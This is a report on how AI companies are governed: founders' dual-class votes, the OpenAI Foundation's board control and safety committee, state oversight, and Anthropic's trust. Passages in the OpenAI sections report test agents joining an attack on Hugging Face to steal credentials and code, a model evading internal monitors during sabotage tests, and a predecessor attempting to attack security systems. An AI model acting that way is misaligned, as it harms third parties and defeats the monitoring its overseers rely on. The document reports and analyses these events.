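To succeed, a guardian has to change a decision, make the change last after the owner responds, and gain more for the mission than the fight costs it. Suppose an intervention is worth *b* to the mission if it lasts, and the mission loses *L* if the owner defeats it, for example because the guardians lose their seats. If *q* is the chance that it lasts, it is worth trying when

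*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

When *b* and *L* are equal, the guardians need a better-than-even chance of winning. Their chance was probably lower in 2021, because Unilever controlled the contracts and Israeli law ruled out a partial withdrawal. If *b* is twenty times *L*, a 5% chance is enough. Directors who believe that an AI model could cause a catastrophe may therefore be right to start a fight they will probably lose.

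Directors could use the same reasoning to justify almost any fight by exaggerating what is at stake, and little would correct guardians who answer to nobody. The fight may also achieve less than they think. Fried and Reiter point out that when a company with guardians gives up a profitable project, companies without them will rush to take it over. Stopping a dangerous model at one company achieves little if a rival releases a similar one a month later.

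By this standard, the directors' best result was in Waterbury. The factory stayed open, Unilever gave up whatever it would have saved by closing it, and the independent board kept its powers for many more years.

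## Do founders with extra votes protect a mission?

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost because another company owned the business they were trying to restrain. Founders can avoid that problem by keeping most of the votes when they sell shares to outsiders. They usually do this with dual-class shares, which give insiders ten votes per share and the public one vote. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 10% of companies going public in the United States had shares with unequal votes in 2000, and about 35% did in 2025. Many of the recent ones are technology companies led by their founders.

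Investors can't replace the board or buy the company without the consent of a founder who holds a majority of the votes. A founder who cares about safety could therefore accept losses that might get another chief executive fired, but the same control equally protects a founder who doesn't care about safety.

### One eleventh of the shares, half of the votes

By the same formula as for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of a company in ten-vote shares has this portion of the votes:

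10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

| Founder's stake | Founder's votes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 13.5% | 61% |
| 9.1% (one eleventh) | 50% |
| 5% | 34% |

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, and his share of the votes is almost exactly what the formula gives. Elon Musk owns 42% of SpaceX, which would give him 88% of the votes if nobody else had ten-vote shares. Some other insiders also have them, and Adams and Ferreira put his actual share of the votes at just over 80%.

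Founders with extra votes can still lose control as the company issues more stock. If a founder owns 20% of a company in ten-vote shares and it doubles its share count by issuing one-vote stock, the founder has 53% of the votes. If it doubles the count again, the founder has 34% and has lost control. In 2014 Google addressed this by creating shares with no votes, which it could give to employees and to the owners of companies it bought. Facebook proposed similar shares in 2016, partly so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his fortune and stay in charge, but dropped the plan after shareholders sued.

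A share can also carry a fixed percentage of the votes, whatever its owner's stake in the profits. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic's founders jointly hold one with 50.1% of the votes, which new stock cannot dilute. A founder with ten-vote shares has to keep at least an eleventh of the company to be sure of half the votes, while a founder with a fixed percentage could give away nearly all their other stock and still have half.

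A founder with a small stake loses little money when the company shows restraint. Suppose delaying an AI model would cost the company $1 billion and spare other people $5 billion of harm. Under the voting rule in Broccardo and colleagues' model, a founder who owns half the company will choose the delay only if they value other people's welfare at more than 11% of their own. A founder who owns an eleventh of the company needs to value it at just over 2%.

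But a founder with a small stake also bears little of the cost of spending that does nothing for the mission. The founder with an eleventh of the company bears only $91 million of the cost of a $1 billion vanity project. Masulis, Wang and Xie, whose work Adams and Ferreira review, studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. Where insiders' votes most exceeded their share of the profits, chief executives earned more and the stock market reacted worse to the companies' acquisitions. The study cannot show that the extra votes caused these results, but one would expect them when insiders are spending mostly other people's money.

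### Young founders and ageing companies

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights, or claims on profits. Companies tended to be worth more where insiders had more cash-flow rights, and less where they had more votes.

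Companies that choose dual-class shares may be unusual to begin with, and Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this. After the correction, the effect of votes nearly vanished, while the effect of cash-flow rights mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction worked, because it relied partly on whether a company was named after a person, and a founder's name may itself affect what investors will pay. The more robust result, on cash-flow rights, still counts against dual-class shares, because they let founders keep control while owning less.

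The market's valuation of dual-class companies also changes with age. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability. It compared them using Tobin's *q*, which measures a company's market value against the value of its assets. At the end of the first year, *q* averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others. The premium lasted about six years, and from the seventh year the dual-class companies were valued lower than their matches.

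Only companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their ownership stake had widened. Investors seem to value a young founder's freedom and to worry about an older founder who has sold shares but kept the votes. The extra votes may not have created the premium, since companies in great demand may get both a high price and founder-friendly terms.

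Research on innovation shows the same pattern. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Kim and Michaely of 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. As these companies aged, their innovation output, profit margins and labor productivity fell relative to single-class companies. Stock prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies adopted dual-class shares, and by 4.4% when mature companies gave them up.

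Extra votes protect chief executives' jobs less than critics suppose. Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and followed them until 2025. In both groups, chief executives had a 7% to 8% chance each year of leaving for reasons other than a sale of the company. But buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. This matters for a mission because a founder with most of the votes can refuse a takeover. Twitter had no such founder, and its directors would have had trouble refusing Musk's offer in 2022.

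Nearly all of this research measures how well shareholders did. If a founder held back a dangerous AI model and the share price fell, the fall would count against dual-class shares in most of these studies.

### Should the extra votes expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder agree to extend them. A founder who was the best person to run the company at 30 may not be at 60, and may own far less of it by then. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some rule for ending the extra votes. Most of these rules applied only when the founder transferred shares or fell below a certain stake, so the founder could avoid triggering them. Of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015, only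 15% had moved to equal votes by the end of the study.

Defenders of dual-class shares usually reply that nobody has to buy them. R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* quotes the legal scholar Daniel Fischel's argument that if investors value votes, they will pay less for shares without them, so the founder bears the cost. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that have listed with dual-class shares since 1980 outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Three years is too short to test an argument about what happens after ten years, however. Adams and Ferreira add that founders who could not keep extra votes might sell less stock to the public.

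Both sides are arguing about fairness to investors, but for AI risk it matters more who gets the power when the founder's votes expire. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, it goes to the other shareholders, who might want to release models faster than the founder does. A company could keep the time limit but let a mission guardian decide whether to extend the founder's votes. The founder would then have to satisfy someone who cares about the mission, though choosing that guardian would raise the same problems that OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's had.

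### Newspaper families

Newspapers offer the best case for using extra votes to protect something other than profit, because a newspaper that investigates its advertisers or the government can lose money by doing its job well. In Gompers and colleagues' data, belonging to a media industry was the strongest predictor of dual-class shares, apart from having a person's name in the company's name.

A trust for the descendants of Adolph Ochs, who bought *The New York Times* in 1896, holds nearly all of the shares that elect about 70% of the company's board. In 2007 a fund manager at Morgan Stanley campaigned against this arrangement, and ordinary shareholders withheld support from the directors they could elect in about 42% of the votes they cast. The family kept control, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake.

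*The Washington Post* is a clearer example of a costly decision. Its parent company went public in June 1971, with the Graham family keeping control. That same week, Katharine Graham had to decide whether to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. A court had just stopped the *New York Times* from printing more of them. The *Post*'s lawyers urged her to wait, because a prosecution could have wrecked the share sale and led to the loss of the company's television licences, but she published. A publisher whom the new shareholders could dismiss might have done the same, but would have had more reason to hesitate.

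Dow Jones, which owned *The Wall Street Journal*, shows the limits of family control. The Bancroft family held about 64% of the company's votes with a quarter of its shares. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share for stock that had been trading at about $36. Many of the Bancrofts thought Murdoch threatened the paper's independence, but enough of them accepted for the sale to go through. They got a committee to protect the newsroom, much as DeepMind's founders got an ethics board. When the *Journal*'s top editor left the next year, the committee learned of it only afterward.

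The extra votes let the Bancrofts refuse any buyer for as long as they wanted, but once they were willing to sell, no one else had the right to block a sale to protect the paper.

### What became of Google's promises?

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, cited these newspaper companies to justify holding shares with ten votes each. They told investors that Google would do good things for the world even if it had to give up some short-term gains.

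Google did so in 2010, when it stopped censoring its search results in China and moved the service to Hong Kong. It lost most of its position in the country with the most internet users. Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, had pushed for the change. Principle was not the only motive, because hackers in China had just broken into Google's systems, but few chief executives would have given up a market that large. By 2018, however, Google's engineers were developing a censored search engine for China, even though Page and Brin still controlled the votes. The company abandoned it after employees and politicians objected.

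In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. The founders could have used their votes to keep the pledge whatever investors thought, just as they could have used them to grant DeepMind the independence it asked for. Staff pressure seems to have done more than the founders' votes to produce the pledge, but neither was enough to preserve it.

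*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies all end up putting financial interest first, whatever their legal structure, because AI is so expensive that they have to keep raising money. This explains OpenAI and Anthropic better than Alphabet, which makes enormous profits from advertising and whose founders can ignore its other shareholders. If Alphabet races anyway, pressure from investors can't be the whole reason. Its leaders may want to win, or fear what will happen to the company if a rival does.

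### Zuckerberg against Meta's other shareholders

At Meta's annual meeting on May 27, 2026, shareholders voted on several proposals about AI. One asked for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI, and another for an assessment of how its AI chatbots affect people's data protection. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the vote totals. A blog post, *Meta AGM Results*, recalculates them without Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes, assuming he cast them all against the proposals.

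| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data oversight | 504 million | 4,447 million | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assessment of AI chatbots | 328 million | 4,629 million | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| End dual-class shares | 1,313 million | 3,648 million | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Zuckerberg's votes decided whether he would keep his extra votes, but they did not decide either AI proposal. Both proposals would have failed under one share, one vote, because about two-thirds of the other votes went against the first and nearly four-fifths against the second. They would also have required only paperwork, not a change to any model.

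Without Zuckerberg's votes, the director John Elkann would have had only 44.6% support, but Zuckerberg would still have had 79.4%. Most of Meta's other shareholders want Zuckerberg on the board, though most also want to take away his extra votes.

Alphabet's shareholders were no keener on AI proposals. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that a proposal on using outside data to train AI won 12.3% of the vote. If Page and Brin opposed it with their 52.9%, at least a quarter of the other votes supported it. A proposal to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI won only 3.7%. Across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Some of the decline may reflect weaker proposals, and Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to tell boards how to organise their oversight. Still,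 such low support gives safety advocates little reason to expect that Meta or Alphabet would become more careful if the founders lost control to their investors.

### Companies built around one person

Musk has defended his wish for more votes partly on safety grounds. He told Tesla's investors that he was not comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that recommend how shareholders vote. The argument has some force if one trusts Musk more than whoever might replace him, but his record at xAI is a reason for doubt.

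Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish the result. xAI had given up this status by May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC investigation. It had not filed the required reports. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and a year later his lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation.

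A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, without the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised. The old legal form would probably not have prevented this, because the laws behind it leave directors so much discretion. The change mainly removed xAI's duty to report, which the company had already been ignoring.

Musk's position has become stronger since SpaceX bought xAI. Before SpaceX's stock market listing, Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of the company's ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. He holds most of those shares, so he can't be removed without his own vote. These rules protect Musk from investors, but xAI's public purpose never had comparable protection from him. To protect it, he would have had to give someone else a veto over changing it, as Ecosia's owners did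 with their golden share.

Mira Murati, who was at the centre of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a public benefit corporation. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board counts for one more than those of all the other directors combined. On a board with four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine. With the same right at OpenAI, Sam Altman could have outvoted the four directors who dismissed him.

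Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has not published its voting terms. When it started in 2024, the company said its business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure, because it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Extra votes could help Sutskever keep that promise if investors grew impatient, but they would also let him drop it, and investors who had waited years for a product would have little reason to object.

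## Can the OpenAI Foundation stop OpenAI today?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and chooses its entire board, which gives it roughly the kind of control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Unlike a founder, it must use this control to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

The arrangement dates from October 28, 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Under OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects in areas such as health and education, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of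 OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either attorney general could have sued to stop the restructuring, but both agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments.

### A quarter of the shares, all of the board

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, that nobody else owns. (When Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", it was confusing the two.)

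The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, lists the powers that come with Class N stock. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission or the governance guidelines, or to sell itself or its main assets. The same applies to issuing more Class N stock, creating most kinds of new stock that vote on directors, and amending the charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. These consent rights, called reserved matters, make it very hard for outsiders to weaken the Foundation's position.

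Other shareholders do have one way to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans, points out that the company's charter also lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation owns a fraction *f* and votes no, the fraction of the other votes needed is

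(2/3) / (1 − *f*)

With the Foundation at 26%, its opponents need 90% of the other votes to remove a director, which they can't reach without Microsoft. If new share sales diluted the Foundation to 15%, they would need 78%. Even if investors removed a director for being unusually cautious, the Foundation would appoint the replacement, so they could not install someone bolder.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up direct control of the business, the sole authority to govern AGI that OpenAI had promised it, and its right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. It now has ordinary shares and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

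Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed. The Foundation's ordinary shares have the same effect. If halting a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the 2025 valuation, more than it plans to spend on grants in a year.

### What the two states obtained

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the company's purpose, but on safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". A director who wants to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to show that the delay is worth the lost revenue. Voting to release the model to please investors would violate the charter.

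Delaware and California obtained nearly identical terms. Those that matter most for control are below, with a weakness in each.

| Condition | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only | Directors ignore profit on safety and security | OpenAI has not published how it defines these terms |
| Safety and Security Committee | A Foundation committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds | The contract behind its approval right is secret |
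| Separate chair | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | Other members may sit on both boards |
| Second separate director | Another Foundation director stays off the company's board, within a year | All the others may sit on both |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free | The Foundation has to ask |
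| Independent majority | Most company directors are not employees and have no compromising ties | The company's board decides who qualifies |
| Notice to the states | 21 days' warning before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The states get a warning, not a veto |

The first of these could be read broadly or narrowly. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, reads "safety" broadly. "We're not just talking about existential threats," he told the Associated Press. UNB, which carried the interview, says the committee's remit includes chatbots that harm users' mental health. But a company lawyer could argue that decisions about lobbying, or how fast to train the next model, are ordinary business in which profit counts.

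### Who decides on a release

A major model passes through several hands before the public can use it:

1. OpenAI's staff test it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, determines whether it has crossed one of the danger thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework and whether the safeguards are good enough.
2. Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release.
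3. Company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the test results.
4. The committee can ask for more information, demand further safeguards, or delay or halt the release.

The Foundation has to act at the fourth step, and the sources seem to differ on whether a model can launch if it does nothing. The California memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right", which suggests that a model cannot be released until the committee agrees. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, likewise reports that the committee has the final say on new models. But OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, which described the committee in 2024, mentions only briefings and an authority to delay. If that is how it works, management can launch a model while the committee is still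 reviewing it. The contract would presumably settle this, but it isn't public.

If management defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. A majority is six, so even if the two who sit only on the Foundation's board voted for replacement, at least four of the others would have to vote to remove their colleagues or themselves.

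### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

The best evidence comes from Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for the data had delayed the model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

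Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than anything known about OpenAI's earlier safety-minded directors. He said under oath that releases had happened later because his committee asked. However, the quoted passages don't identify the models or the reasons, and it is unclear whether the delays lasted days or months. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked management to give up much. Kolter also had some reason to present his committee as effective.

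GPT-6 Astra should have been a harder case. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous level in its framework, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and had held back one large training run until August 28. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

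Neither that account nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the committee, so the delay is evidence that OpenAI's management will slow down after a scare, but not that the Foundation made it do so. If the committee has the final say, it must at least have allowed the release. The test results gave reasons both for and against releasing Astra. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried, whereas its predecessor had tried 56% of the time. But Astra was also harder to monitor, and when testers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The committee has published nothing about these findings or how it weighed them.

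OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say what safeguards a model at the critical level would need. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra did. On August 18 it promised to update the framework and slowed some training in the meantime, but its staff had to work out the protections as they went along.

### The Hugging Face attack came before any release

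The worst safety failure since the restructuring involved models OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026 about 700 of its AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and stole credentials and copies of private code. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier points when OpenAI might have prevented this. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on these tests, and a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

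These were safety decisions, but the four-step release process would not have caught any of them because nobody was proposing a release. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring if it had known about the problem. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The power to halt releases does little about dangers that arise inside the company, and some OpenAI staff now worry more about those dangers.

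The legal rules have the same gap. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating this policy, but it mostly covers models released to outsiders, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The Preparedness Framework is stricter and also covers models used internally.

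### A committee without a staff

The committee can only act on what it knows, and its members are part-time. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had recruited staff to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

This is partly the Foundation's own choice. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's decision stands if it and the company disagree about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs. It could demand a team of engineers with access to every unreleased model. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to have had a different role in mind for the Foundation. He testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

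The committee therefore depends on people who work for the company it oversees, and they may have become more reluctant to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. One of them had been investigating why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so the committee lost people who knew a lot about what it was supposed to oversee.

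### Nine people on both boards

At OpenAI, 82% of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, since a separate board might learn little about the business. But among Danish foundation-owned companies, profits were highest when no more than a quarter of the foundation's directors sat on both boards.

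Directors who sit on both boards owe duties to the mission at the Foundation, but must balance it against profit in most of the company's business. The memorandum requires them to take a yearly course on the difference between these duties, taught by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Several also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman and Adam D'Angelo, an original member of the safety committee, personally owned shares in it.

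In its September review, the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments to the states. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it was keeping eight more, about which little is public. It considered three potentially broken, which were the commitments to consider only the mission on safety, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. It called OpenAI's efforts to protect teenagers partly compliant and could not yet judge the remaining three. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral. The potential breaches are also unproven, since a bad safety failure, for example, doesn't prove that directors were thinking about profit. The review is more useful for showing how many of the commitments outsiders cannot check.

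The second separate director was one of the unsettled items, and OpenAI had until late October to make the appointment. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it had chosen Paul Christiano.

### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and worked for the US government on testing AI models. In 2023, the old board considered him and other safety researchers as new members but could not agree on whom to add. He is now a Foundation director, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

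Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the version he posted to an online forum. He said his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and asked people to judge the company by results that outsiders can verify.

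Christiano's appointment does bring OpenAI legitimacy at a convenient time, though. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum that the agreement required and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. In the forum discussion, one critic left a shared community of safety researchers over the appointment and argued that association with OpenAI makes such people less candid. Another commenter trusted Christiano to resign and publicly explain why if the role turned out to be empty. Asked about a non-disparagement agreement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard one when he left in 2021 and had not addressed it publicly before. He said he owned no OpenAI shares.

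His vote alone won't decide much. If the four people who were on the committee when it became independent of management in 2024 are all still on it, three of its five members sit on both boards. But he can understand the test results without relying on management's summary, which few directors of any company could do, and his public resignation would be very damaging to OpenAI. His expertise and the threat of resignation could get him concessions that his vote wouldn't. There is no public evidence yet that he has changed a decision.

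### Who can make the Foundation act?

The people the Foundation is meant to benefit can't vote out directors who neglect its mission. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in the state. Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could sue if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A court would probably hesitate to overrule a committee that had studied the evidence and made a judgment, but it might be more willing to overrule one that had never asked for the evidence.

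The states also have formal access to OpenAI's leaders. Foundation directors must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls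 OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a foundation, so the state could have brought much the same case against one of them. The suit is still a more ambitious use of public power than Pennsylvania's intervention at Hershey, because an injunction could affect how OpenAI tests its models, whereas Pennsylvania's attorney general only had to block a sale.

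Attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI is a huge employer. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argues that the law should have prevented the restructuring unless OpenAI proved that it would advance the mission, and that the restructuring went ahead because of politics. Altman said at the time that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if sued, though the Wall Street Journal had reported that its executives discussed doing so. Bonta's willingness to sue a year later suggests that the company's importance to the state gives it only limited protection.

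Musk sued to enforce the mission as a private citizen. According to Obsolete, the judge had indicated before the trial that she could block the restructuring if he had the legal right to challenge it. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed his claims, which left the restructuring in place. The verdict did not decide whether the Foundation is keeping its promises to the states. Musk was not a party to those agreements, and his defeat did not prevent California from suing six months later. The most useful part of the trial for judging the Foundation was the testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

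### What a stock market listing could reopen

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control. The Foundation's Class N shares would still give it the right to appoint the board, and the company would need its consent to create most new classes of stock with votes on directors.

But investors and the banks selling the shares may ask for changes. They might want a narrow definition of "safety and security", so that the committee could not delay a product for reasons they considered vague, or a stronger right to remove directors. They might even ask the Foundation to give up Class N, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board. Its directors could lawfully agree only if they thought this served the mission, but they might persuade themselves that it did, because a richer OpenAI could spend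 more on safety and the Foundation would have more to give away.

Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for other investors to remove directors. As at Anthropic, a listing would let many more shareholders sue over the balance between profit and purpose. The mission-only rule should protect directors who halt a model for safety, as long as a court agrees that safety was the reason.

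A listing could help the Foundation in one respect, because OpenAI would have to describe its governance to investors in far more detail than it has given the public, perhaps including the contract that defines the committee's approval right. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that this contract and the Class N powers will survive the listing. If the Foundation agreed to weaken the Class N powers, California and Delaware would get 21 days' notice and would have to decide whether to go to court to stop the change.

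## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, ahead of OpenAI's planned offering. Like OpenAI, it has a body that guards its mission and picks most of its directors. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. The listing left that right in place but gave the founders control of the other three seats.

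The trust can now overrule Anthropic's outside investors fairly easily, because the investors have very little power left. It can overrule the founders only if all four of its directors vote together, and the founders, with help from the company's employees, may be able to deprive it of one of those directors.

### The design of 2023

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law does too little to protect the public. AI might affect the public enormously, but the public can't refuse to deal with a company that treats it badly, as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic's directors were already free to consider the public's interests, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them, so a director who ignored the public had little to fear.

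Anthropic therefore created a shareholder with no interest in profit. It issued a special class of stock, Class T, to a trust with the same purpose as the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), John Morley of Yale Law School and other lawyers who helped design the trust describe it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees manage it to achieve a goal, not to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a bad trustee to court, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its own rules must specify who can sue.

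The trust's power grew in stages, from electing one of five directors to two and then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It also gave investors their own board seat to represent their views directly.

Anthropic expected the trustees to think about extreme events rather than interfere in everyday business. For example, they were supposed to make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to check a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. The company called the trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

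Trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's review of the company's charter, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. The trust cannot veto these decisions itself, but the notice gives it time to act through its directors.

### Five kinds of share

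By the time of the listing, Anthropic had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
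| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

(Despite the name, Anthropic's Class N is nothing like the OpenAI Foundation's Class N, which appoints a whole board.)

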